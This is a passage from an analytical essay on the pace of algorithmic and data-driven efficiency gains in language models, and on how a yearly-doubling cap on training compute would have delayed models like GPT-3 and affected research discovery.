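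By this method, the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold saving per year. The estimate is very uncertain: in the version that Ho and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a yearly saving of 64-fold to 1.5-fold. The March 2024 preprint gave a much narrower 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, later explained that the wider interval came from updated data.

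The range is wide partly because newer models were usually also bigger, which makes it hard to separate statistically how much each of date and size lowered the loss.

Extended over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, the estimate implies that better algorithms helped as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute grew by a factor of 22 billion. The 22,000 is an extrapolation that the team itself called naive, and the dataset contains no gain of even 10,000. When the team instead compared particular models with later ones that matched their performance, the savings came more slowly. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months (a 2.0-fold saving per year), and the compute needed to match ALiBi, a later model, halved every 16.6 months (1.7-fold per year).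 Both rates are close to the rate for AlexNet. Each of these figures rests on only a handful of models, which is why the team preferred the formula.

The fit gives little evidence about whether the pace changed over time. Progress looks much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but there is hardly any difference with other dividing years. The largest single step was the Transformer, equivalent to an estimated 9.6 times more compute in the published version (range 4 to 35), or about two years of average progress.

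### Dividing the credit

The share of the SAT solvers' progress due to software depends on whether the software or the computer changes first. If the software changes first, it adds 41 problems and the new computer adds the remaining 97. If the computer changes first, it adds 27 and the software adds 111. Neither order is more correct, so the gain can be divided using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each one's contribution over all possible orders. Software gets (41 + 111) ÷ 2 = 76 of the 138 extra problems, or 55%, and hardware gets 62, or 45%.

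Ho and colleagues applied this rule to the improvement in perplexity that their formula predicts. In the preprint, scaling accounted for 81% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network (an older design that reads text one word at a time) and GPT-3. More parameters contributed 49% and more text contributed 32%. Better algorithms accounted for the other 19%. In the published version, the split is 76% and 24%. Depending on which models they compared, scaling accounted for 60 to 95% of the gains.

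Erdil and Besiroglu applied the same rule to image recognition and attributed a larger share of the progress to algorithms, between 25 and 70%. The table shows some of their comparisons alongside the published figures for language models. The LSTM is an improved recurrent network, and BiT-L and ViT-e are later and much larger image models. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100%.

| Comparison | More compute and data | Better algorithms |
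|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 57% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 76% | 24% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 29% | 71% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 58% | 42% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 75% | 25% |

### Why a share of the gains doesn't give a delay

The shares depend on which two models are compared, so the 81% doesn't show that a cap on compute would have stopped most of the progress. From the 2018 Transformer to GPT-3, the formula attributes only 7% of the progress to algorithms, although research hadn't slowed down. In the formula, algorithms improve only as time passes. Little time passed between these two models, while training runs grew enormously, so nearly all the progress was bound to be attributed to scaling.

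The estimated pace of algorithmic progress is almost identical in image recognition and language. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 9 months for images (with an uncertainty interval of 4 to 25 months) and every 8 months for text. The shares of progress attributed to algorithms differ greatly, however, because they also depend on how fast compute and data grew and on how the researchers measured performance.

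Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year in two hypothetical fields, while training compute doubles 1.5 times a year in the first and 4.5 times in the second. Algorithms then contribute half of the doublings in effective compute in the first field and a quarter in the second. If compute is capped at one doubling a year, effective compute doubles 2.5 times a year in both fields, so a target 30 doublings away takes 12 years. Without the cap, it would have taken 10 years in the first field and 5 in the second. Under a given cap, the date therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and the share of progress that came from algorithms affects only how much later that date is than it would have been without the cap.

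Hernandez and Brown estimated the actual growth in effective compute from 2012 to 2018 at 7.5 million-fold. They multiplied OpenAI's estimate of a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used for the largest training runs by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

In the discussion under *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an online summary of the image-recognition study, one commenter argued that since algorithms had contributed about as much as compute and data, stopping the growth of the largest runs would at most roughly double the time to reach a given capability. This is correct if half of all doublings of effective compute come from algorithms and the halt doesn't slow them. The same calculation with 19% would make the wait more than five times as long, but the 19% is a share of the fall in perplexity, and the delay depends on the share of doublings. The growth factors that Ho and colleagues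 give for 2014 to 2023 assign about 42% of the doublings to algorithms, which makes the wait 2.4 times as long.

Another commenter objected that splitting past gains between algorithms and compute cannot predict what would happen if compute stopped growing, because algorithmic progress would slow too. None of the studies here measures s, the share of algorithmic progress tied to compute.

In the same discussion, one of the study's authors also advised against using the model for unusual combinations of compute and algorithms. The model treats the two as interchangeable because the data contain too few such combinations to test that assumption. In a capped world, most combinations would be unusual in this way. By 2026, for example, developers might have very modern methods but only 2018 levels of training compute.

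For GPT-3, then, a replay needs a yearly rate, r, at which the required compute falls after May 2020:

FLOP needed in year Y = 3.1 × 10²³ ÷ r^(Y − 2020.4)

The compute needed to train a GPT-3-level model falls every year as algorithms improve, while the compute allowed under the cap rises. Such a model becomes possible when the two meet. As long as the cap doesn't slow algorithmic progress, the rate of that progress before 2020 doesn't affect when this happens.

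### Do better laboratories distort the estimate?

The formula for language models assumes that every developer has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption can't be true and may bias the result in either direction.

If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit overestimates the effect of data, because it includes data but not the quality of each laboratory's methods. It then attributes too little of the improvement to the passage of time, and so underestimates algorithmic progress. The fit can instead overestimate algorithmic progress if a laboratory with better methods forgoes a huge dataset because its models are already ahead. Whitfill thinks either pattern is plausible.

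To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated models with the real publication dates and dataset sizes and a known rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when models with better methods tended to use more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they tended to use less. The exact numbers depend on how much the laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

One comparison hints that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, the exponent β, which measures how strongly more data lowers the loss, is about 0.37, but they got about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is divided by β, so if their β is nine times too small, progress would look nine times too fast. With a full correction, the compute needed for a given perplexity would halve every six years instead of every eight months, an efficiency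 gain of about 12% a year.

Whitfill calls this a first pass and describes the evidence for it as weak in *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*, a short summary of the note. The two exponents could differ for other reasons, and most of the models in the dataset fall in a range of sizes where a high and a low exponent fit about equally well. A saving of 12% a year is also hard to reconcile with the direct comparisons. Hernandez and Brown retrained the image models themselves, so differences in how laboratories chose dataset sizes couldn't have biased their result this way, and they still found 1.7-fold a year. The bias is a good reason to distrust the 8-month figure, but a ninefold correction probably goes too far.

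### What the rates mix together

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objects that "algorithmic progress" lumps together things that behave very differently. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models and says so, sorts them into five groups:

- changes to the core learning method, such as the network's design
- techniques that let a model handle longer texts
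- engineering that gets more out of particular chips
- better data
- additions such as training on human ratings and long reasoning before an answer, which let a model do new things and are hard to express as a saving of compute

Most people picture only the first group when they hear "algorithms", and Byrnes thinks it has improved surprisingly little. Apart from the Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, the estimated gain is less than tenfold from 2018 to 2026, or about 30% a year. The estimate allows a factor of up to three for models that use only some of their parameters on each word, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes together, and two for everything else.

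A cap measured in operations affects these groups differently. Engineering that makes chips run closer to their top speed saves time and money, but the training run still takes the same number of FLOP, so under a growth cap it would not make any model possible sooner. In 2025 Amodei guessed that progress was about fourfold a year, and Byrnes suspects that this figure counts some of this engineering twice. When a company buys more chips, they often run less efficiently until its engineers fix the problem. The fix can be counted as better algorithms even though the purchase was already counted as more compute.

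Byrnes checks the argument against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, engineering 2.5 and better data 8. Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations, together by a factor of 40, or 1.7-fold a year. Counting the operations gives a similar answer. Training nanochat for three hours on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 40% of their peak speed, takes around 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is about 55 times less than Epoch AI's figure for GPT-2, or a 1.8-fold reduction each year.

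Readers disputed parts of this account. One listed more than a dozen recent techniques that Byrnes's main source hadn't tested, including one training method that the reader estimated was worth a factor of 2 on its own. Another argued that training on human ratings does save compute, because a small model trained this way can match a larger one that wasn't. This seems right if a GPT-3-level model is defined by what it can do. After the first round of comments, Byrnes raised the estimate for the core methods from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of 10.

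Byrnes also thinks the 8-month figure largely results from bigger training runs, because some methods save more compute in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) reports a total gain of only about 20-fold for small training runs, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated.

### Which rates a replay should try

In a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho accepted much of the criticism and called Whitfill's argument potentially devastating. The published ranges he collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. He still raised his own best guess to about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. This estimate includes post-training, which the 2024 paper left out, and Ho says progress may have sped up recently. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 16-fold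 to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

Ho is uneasy about what his guess of a tenfold efficiency gain per year implies. Nearly six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, so DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient. The two designs don't look nearly that different, and he suspects that better data explains much of the gap. The narrower comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b gives a two- to fivefold efficiency gain per year.

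A replay should therefore try rates of 1.5-fold, threefold and tenfold. The 1.5-fold rate is the bottom of the interval published by Ho and colleagues, and is a little below the results of the direct comparisons. Threefold is close to their central estimate and within the range from gpt-oss-20b. Tenfold is Ho's newer guess. It describes recent years better than the 2010s, but recent years are what matter under a cap. The last column shows what each rate would mean for GPT-3 in 2030, using a single A100 chip at its peak speed.

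| Saving per year | Compute needed halves every | Time to train a GPT-3-level model after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 20 months | 200 days |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 5 hours |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | a tenth of a second |

A tenth of a second isn't credible, so a tenfold yearly gain can't hold for a whole decade on a fixed target, though it might for a few years. Even five hours looks optimistic beside the record for GPT-2, which suggests that the true rate for a model at GPT-3's level is between the low and middle rates. All three rates also come from a period when compute grew four- or fivefold a year, so if s is above zero, a replay has to use lower ones.

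## How much of the progress came from better data?

The yearly savings of 1.5-fold, threefold and tenfold include gains from better data as well as better algorithms, and a cap on compute would affect some kinds of data much more than others. A program that filters out bad web pages needs little compute and runs on ordinary computers, but training on text written by GPT-4 requires GPT-4 to have been trained first.

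"Better data" can mean more text. Every extra word a model trains on adds to its training compute, so a cap directly restricts this kind of improvement. Ho and colleagues attribute 32% of the improvement up to GPT-3 to more text. Developers can also select text better, so that a model learns more from the same number of words, or they can have text made for training, by paying people to write or label it or by generating it with another model. Both methods save compute in the training run, though producing the text may take a lot of compute or money elsewhere.

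### The case that data did most of the work

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really data progress, which Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter, considers the best argument for the importance of data. Millidge points to Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025 that performs vastly better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, despite a nearly identical design and training method. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which closely resemble the tests used to compare models. Millidge likens the result to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores, and expects that a GPT-4-sized model trained on the kind of text used for GPT-3 would do substantially worse on every benchmark, even if there were enough of that text.

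Qwen3's dataset is also bigger than Llama 2's, so some of its lead came from more compute. Comparisons between finished models often mix causes in this way. In the comments under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a reader pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of everyday common sense with about a tenth of the compute. The reader took this as evidence of large gains without generated data or data made to resemble the tests. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training text included 4 million books, about twenty times as much book text as the other two had. Either explanation could be right, because DeepMind's methods and data both differed from its rivals'.

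Millidge admits to arguing from experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposes an experiment that would help settle the question. It would train models with old and new recipes, each on both old and new text, using the same amount of compute for every model.

### Seven recipes and seven text collections

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an experiment of this kind in 2026, using seven model recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Each recipe is a published set of choices about the network's design, training procedure and settings. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the newest was that of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from a scrape of the whole web,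 filtered by a classifier, a small program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

The team trained models from scratch at five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination and budget, they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text. They then scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, and calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or collection needed to match an older one's score.

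| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute saving | Saving per year | Equivalent years of a doubling cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer text | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold | 3.6 |
| Newer recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold | 1.9 |
| Both together | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold | 3.9 |

The savings in the first two rows are for the largest budget. Newer text saved 3.24 times as much compute as newer recipes did. In doublings, the unit needed for a replay, data contributed about two thirds of the separate gains.

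Newer text and a newer recipe together reduce the compute needed 15-fold, surprisingly less than the 44-fold, or 1.88-fold a year, they would save if their separate savings multiplied. The team did find that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact, since adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the text explains 88% of the variation in test scores across all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. But effects that add in test points don't necessarily multiply in compute, and the team trained each of those 49 models only once. The joint rate of 1.57-fold a year is safer for a replay because it comes from comparing a complete 2019 model with a complete 2025 one.

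The twelvefold saving at this scale came from which pages the model was trained on, not from having more text. At the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains on around 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has more than that.

The result also depends heavily on the tests. The Pile, a later collection, did much worse than OpenWebText, even though its makers deliberately combined 22 different sources, including scientific papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates. Little of that helps with multiple-choice questions in plain English. A test of programming or legal knowledge might have reversed the ranking. The experiment also left out generated text and newly written expert material. The team expects the uncertainty about recipes to be larger than its error bars, because results at this scale are sensitive to training settings that it could only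 partly tune.

Patel's team thinks research on models still mattered, mainly because it made very large runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory. Many of the best-known innovations address these problems but save little compute in a small run. The team also suspects that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb a lot of mediocre text along with the good.

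These limitations are serious for forecasting the largest models of 2026, since even GPT-3 used 31,000 times as much compute as the biggest run in the experiment. But the small scale is an advantage for studying a replay under a cap. The AlexNet-anchored ceiling would have reached 10¹⁹ FLOP in early 2017, so the experiment's budgets are close to what developers would have had in the first years of the cap. Innovations whose only benefit was to make huge runs possible would have been of little use to those developers.

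### Why estimates based on loss mostly miss this

Ho and colleagues measured progress by perplexity, which may miss some of the gains from better data. Selecting better training pages may help a model answer science questions without making it much better at predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article. Comparing each model's loss on its own training text wouldn't measure these gains either, because text that is easy to predict gives a low loss whatever its quality.

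This caused some confusion about *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study from MIT. The study accounts for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated. Better data is one possible explanation for the remaining factor of 3.2. One reader cited the study to support Millidge's view. Another pointed out that a naive reading of the numbers would imply that data contributed at most a factor of about three in eleven years.

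Alex Fogelson, one of the study's authors, replied that the study doesn't claim that data fills the gap or explains improvements in capability more broadly. The study's efficiency gains refer only to loss. Fogelson thinks that many specific innovations led to many specific changes in what models can do, and that these are hard to count in the same units.

So the study is weak evidence for or against Millidge. A replay also can't simply multiply the 2.8-fold yearly saving from the perplexity data by Patel's 1.51-fold saving from newer text, because the two figures come from different scales and measures of success. Patel's combined rate, which includes data, is still only 1.57-fold. Since a GPT-3-level model is defined by what it can do, test scores are the more relevant measure.

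### Selecting text at larger budgets

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) covers much more of the compute range relevant under a cap. A team that included researchers at Apple trained more than 500 models, using from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP for each. The ceiling anchored on AlexNet would have risen from the bottom of this range to the top between May 2016 and May 2026.

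BETR ranks web pages by how closely they resemble practice questions from a set of benchmarks, and keeps the highest-ranked pages. To reach the same scores on those benchmarks, training on the selected pages took 4.7 times less compute than training on unselected pages from the same collection, and 1.8 to 2.8 times less than using the best existing filters. One of those filters came from DataComp-LM, a 2024 project for comparing training sets. In DataComp-LM's comparisons, most of the older web collections are within about a factor of three of each other in the compute needed for a given score.

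These results make Patel's twelvefold saving look high. OpenWebText was already a selected collection, yet replacing it saved more than twice as much compute as BETR saved over no selection. The choice of tests could account for much of the difference. BETR reduced compute 10.4-fold on a set of easy science questions but only 1.8-fold on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. On 39 benchmarks that BETR hadn't targeted, its model did slightly worse than one trained with the DataComp-LM filter. Some of the apparent saving comes from preparing the model for particular tests, as Millidge's comparison with IQ scores suggests.

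How strict a filter should be depends on the compute budget. BETR worked best when it kept only the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the top 30% at 10²³. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that with enough compute and a limited supply of text, it was best not to filter at all. Patel's team similarly argued that for large models, a strict filter leaves so little text that the model has to train on it dozens of times, which hurts performance. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) partly contradicts this, finding that with suitable training settings, up to ten passes over strictly filtered text could beat a single pass over a collection ten times larger.

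Developers under a cap could have selected data strictly and still had enough. In December 2026, a run at the ceiling of 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP would need about 170 billion tokens. The larger of the BETR team's two web collections has 24 trillion, many of them near-duplicates. Keeping only 3% would leave 720 billion, about four times as many as the run could use. Selection helps most when text is plentiful and compute is scarce, as they would be under the cap.

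Data still matters at somewhat larger compute budgets. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites runs by Nvidia in which 8-billion-parameter models each trained on a trillion tokens, using more than five times the compute the cap would allow in 2026. Their average scores on ten tests ranged from 53.2 to 60.1, depending on which of three filtered web collections they trained on. This spread is bigger than the gain from the change in network design that the paper studies.

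### Which of this data would exist under a cap?

Collecting web pages and removing duplicates and junk takes storage, bandwidth and ordinary processors, but no large training run, so a cap on the size of training runs would not have restricted it. People would have kept writing web pages and upvoting links on Reddit, and developers who couldn't improve their models with bigger runs would have had more reason to collect and clean this data.

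Filtering with a classifier needs a little more compute, although the classifier itself can be tiny. In the BETR experiments, a very simple one did at least as well as language models with up to 302 million parameters. But it was trained on 10 million pages that a larger network, similar to BERT, had compared with the benchmark questions. The cap would not have allowed the compute for BERT-Large until December 2021. Smaller networks worked nearly as well, so the delay could have been shorter.

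Some popular filters depend on much stronger models. The FineWeb-Edu filter was trained on pages graded by language models, and the DataComp-LM filter was trained partly on OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of questions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. Under the cap, neither filter would have been available as early. But this dependence seems avoidable. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, selecting pages that resembled a 2019 set of mathematics problems generated by a simple program gave an average score of 60.4, compared with 60.2 for selecting pages that resembled the examples behind the DataComp-LM filter and 56.0 for no selection.

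The cap could also have made it harder to tell which data filters work best. Developers compare filters by training models on the filtered data and testing them, but weak models fail hard tests however good their data is. In the BETR experiments, models trained on most of the datasets beat random guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only once they had 7 billion parameters and had been trained on 140 billion tokens. That takes 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which the cap would not have allowed until May 2026. Developers could still have compared filters using easier tests, or by measuring the probability that a model assigns to the right answer. Progress on harder skills might still have been slower, because researchers would have had little evidence of which filters improved them.

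Text written by models can be very useful for training. *Physics of Language Models* describes a model that often couldn't answer questions about a fact after training on the same wording 100 times, but could after training on varied wordings. Models can reword text in bulk. Nemotron-CC, the source of the best collection in the Nvidia runs, contains 1.9 trillion tokens of rephrased text.

Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training a model of the same size on it. Under a cap that doubled yearly, generating an entire training set this way would delay the training run by only about five months, even if that computation counted towards the limit. The main constraint is the quality of the model that writes the data. Ho notes in Epoch AI's newsletter that the usual compute figures leave out the larger model that produced the data, and that training on an existing model's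 output makes its abilities easier to reproduce but doesn't advance the frontier. The developer of the first GPT-3-level model under a cap could not have used text from an earlier model of that level. A weaker model could still reword pages, and in games or mathematics, where a program can check the result, a model can learn from its own attempts, as AlphaGo Zero did. Neither method replaces the explanations and worked answers that GPT-4 has supplied to later models.

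Text written by experts is expensive. According to Ho, Surge AI, a company that sells such data, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated tasks for models to practise on. Much less of this money would probably have been available under the cap, which in 2026 would still have limited training runs to less compute than GPT-3 used. Cheap labelling would have survived, since researchers had labelled AlexNet's training photographs before the AI boom. Losing the expensive data matters little for GPT-3, which learned from text that people had written for other reasons. It matters more for GPT-4 and a great deal for later models.

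The compute-tied share, s, would be close to 0 for crawling and selecting text, close to 1 for text that needs a strong model to write it, and somewhere between for expert-written text. The data gains left under a cap would therefore come mostly from selection. OpenAI had already used a classifier to filter GPT-3's web pages, so part of that gain was in place by 2020. If GPT-3's filter was somewhere between no selection and the best filters of 2024, the BETR results suggest that better selection could still have cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 to 4.7. With compute doubling yearly, that would bring a GPT-3-level model forward by ten months to a little over two years. Patel's twelvefold saving would bring it forward by three and a half years, but that figure starts from GPT-2's data and probably overstates the gain from selection.

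The gain from filtering is limited, so a replay shouldn't extend it as a yearly rate into the 2030s. Patel's team points out that most of the collections it tested are subsets of the same web archive. Once developers have found the best pages in that archive, further filtering will add little.

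## Would researchers under a cap have found the same algorithms?

Researchers find better algorithms largely by training models to see what works. Two studies reach different conclusions about how much a shortage of compute would slow this work. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked up the compute behind 36 innovations and concluded that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiments are the bottleneck and conclude that if compute grows half as fast, capability will also grow half as fast. Barnett's result suggests that the compute-tied share, s, is low, while Whitfill and colleagues set it at 1 in their model.

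### What 36 innovations took to develop

Barnett started from two open models whose developers had described their training in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The catalogue lists pre-training innovations that these models or their direct predecessors used, from changes in network design to methods for splitting a training run across many chips. For each innovation, Barnett found the paper that introduced it, added up the operations used to train every model in the paper, and recorded the combined speed of the hardware.

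Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation to develop. Most of these nine rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to check that it still learns. Some still needed a lot of hardware, such as a 2021 method for spreading a model over a large cluster, which needed hardware as fast as about 1,500 A100 chips.

For the other 27, compute per paper grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.86 to 3.38. The largest training runs grew four- or fivefold a year, so a typical published innovation used a shrinking fraction of the compute in a frontier run. This is some evidence that researchers don't have to test everything at close to full scale.

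Barnett found that a limit set at GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. The chip result is weaker because 13 innovations have no hardware figure, including ten of the twelve that used the most compute. Barnett also expects caps to matter more in future, because the median innovation that needs real computation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028 if the trend continues.

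### The same innovations under a rising ceiling

Barnett tested only fixed limits, but a growth cap is much stricter in its early years. The cap that starts at AlexNet's training compute and doubles yearly would not have reached GPT-2's training compute until September 2024. In the table below, the dates and the compute per paper come from Barnett's catalogue, and the last two columns are a separate calculation.

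| Innovation | Published | Compute in the paper (FLOP) | Ceiling at that date (FLOP) | Paper ÷ ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | August 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 |
| AdamW | November 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 |
| Tensor parallelism | September 2019 | 7.0 × 10²² | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1,200 |
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.2 |
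| Rotary position embedding | February 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 0.6 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | March 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 310 |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 |
| DeepSeekMoE | January 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 100 |

Byte-pair encoding breaks rare words into reusable pieces. AdamW adjusts a network's parameters, RMSNorm keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and rotary position embedding encodes each word's position in the text. FlashAttention computes the Transformer's attention step while moving less data to and from memory. Tensor parallelism splits single layers of a model across chips. The Chinchilla scaling laws can be used to balance a model's size against its amount of training text, and DeepSeekMoE uses only part of the model to process each word.

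Taken at face value, these figures suggest that a cap would have hindered discovery. Only 12 of the 36 innovations were under the ceiling, and nine of those needed almost no computation. The other 27 innovations needed more, and only three of them were under the ceiling, one by less than 1%.

But the catalogue gives the total compute for a whole paper, while a growth cap limits each training run. The Transformer paper used 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, more than three times the ceiling. According to Epoch AI, training the model itself took 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which the cap would have allowed. Nine innovations, including the Transformer, exceeded the ceiling by a factor of 1.1 to about 7. If the largest run made up the same share of each paper's total as it did for the Transformer, a little under a fifth, the cap would have allowed eight of the nine on the day they appeared. That would bring the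 number of allowed innovations to 20 out of 36, close to Barnett's half.

The remaining 15 exceeded the ceiling by more than a factor of ten. Only three are older than GPT-3, and two of those are ways to split a model across many chips, which nobody would have needed for the small models of the time. The other 12 date from 2022 or later and include the Chinchilla scaling laws and four of DeepSeek's own five innovations. A cap on single runs would therefore have done little to stop researchers from finding the algorithms behind GPT-3, but it would have interfered much more with the later work that made models of GPT-3's level cheaper.

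Researchers might still have done some of that later work at a smaller scale. For example, they could have done a rougher version of the Chinchilla experiments with training runs hundreds of times smaller.

### What the published totals leave out

Barnett's totals are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, because papers report the experiments that worked and leave out failed trials and early exploration. This matters less under a cap on single runs, which would allow any number of failures as long as each stays under the limit. Barnett's caps on operations would instead limit everything an organisation computes in a given period, so every failure would use up part of the allowance. Under those caps, the finding that half of the innovations would have fitted is too optimistic.

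The totals also leave out later checks. Developers rarely trust a result from small models until somebody has repeated it on larger ones, and this can take more compute than the original work. One innovation in the catalogue is training a model to fill a gap in the middle of a text. The experiments in the original paper took 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek used another 8.6 × 10²² in 2024 to validate the method. But a developer under a cap would have had less to check, because its largest model would have been much smaller.

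Researchers would also have changed how they worked. Barnett's figures come from a period when the leading laboratories had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. With less compute, they could have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones sooner and chosen problems that needed less of it. Barnett's estimate of the damage is therefore too high.

DeepSeek is the usual example of this kind of efficiency. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, points out that its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model, while export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best hardware. But DeepSeek's compute was scarce only by the standards of 2024. Two of the designs that made V3 efficient, DeepSeekMoE and a memory-saving form of attention, each took about a hundred times as much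 compute to develop as the AlexNet-anchored ceiling would have allowed.

A larger limitation is that the catalogue counts every innovation equally, so half of the list could account for most of the efficiency gain or very little of it. As a next step, Barnett suggests estimating each innovation's compute-equivalent gain. A cap on single runs would have allowed the Transformer, which is probably the most valuable item on the list.

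### The argument that progress follows compute

Whitfill and colleagues ask what follows if only experimental compute limits the supply of new algorithms. They don't examine individual innovations.

Their measure of capability comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, timed by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. Call the time horizon Y, training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A. The first assumption is that Y depends only on effective compute, A × C. If a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%, then

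growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Growth here means the proportional rate, or the slope of the line on a logarithmic chart.

The second assumption describes how A improves, and comes from a standard economic model of research:

gain in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional rate:

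growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

Now let E grow steadily. Whenever A grows too slowly to keep up, E^λ pulls ahead of A^β and the growth of A speeds up. Whenever A grows too fast, its growth slows down. It settles at the rate where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which is

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

If experimental and training compute both grow at the same rate g, putting this into the first equation gives

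growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that the whole multiplier on g is constant. Capability growth is then proportional to compute growth.

A cap that cut the growth of compute from 4.5-fold to twofold a year would slow progress to 46% of its former pace, the ratio of the two growth rates (ln 2 ÷ ln 4.5). Ten years' worth of progress would then take almost 22 years. Algorithmic progress alone would slow by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year, and under the cap this would fall to about 1.8-fold.

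The slowdown would be gradual, because A takes time to settle at its new rate. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment at a matter of months when compute grows quickly. With λ = 1, the half-life is about five and a half months if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and a year if compute doubles annually.

### How much the Llama and Qwen test supports

If γ is constant, models built with the same methods at different sizes should fall on a straight line when log time horizon is plotted against log training compute, and the lines for different families should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured the Llama models' time horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated those of the Qwen models from benchmark scores.

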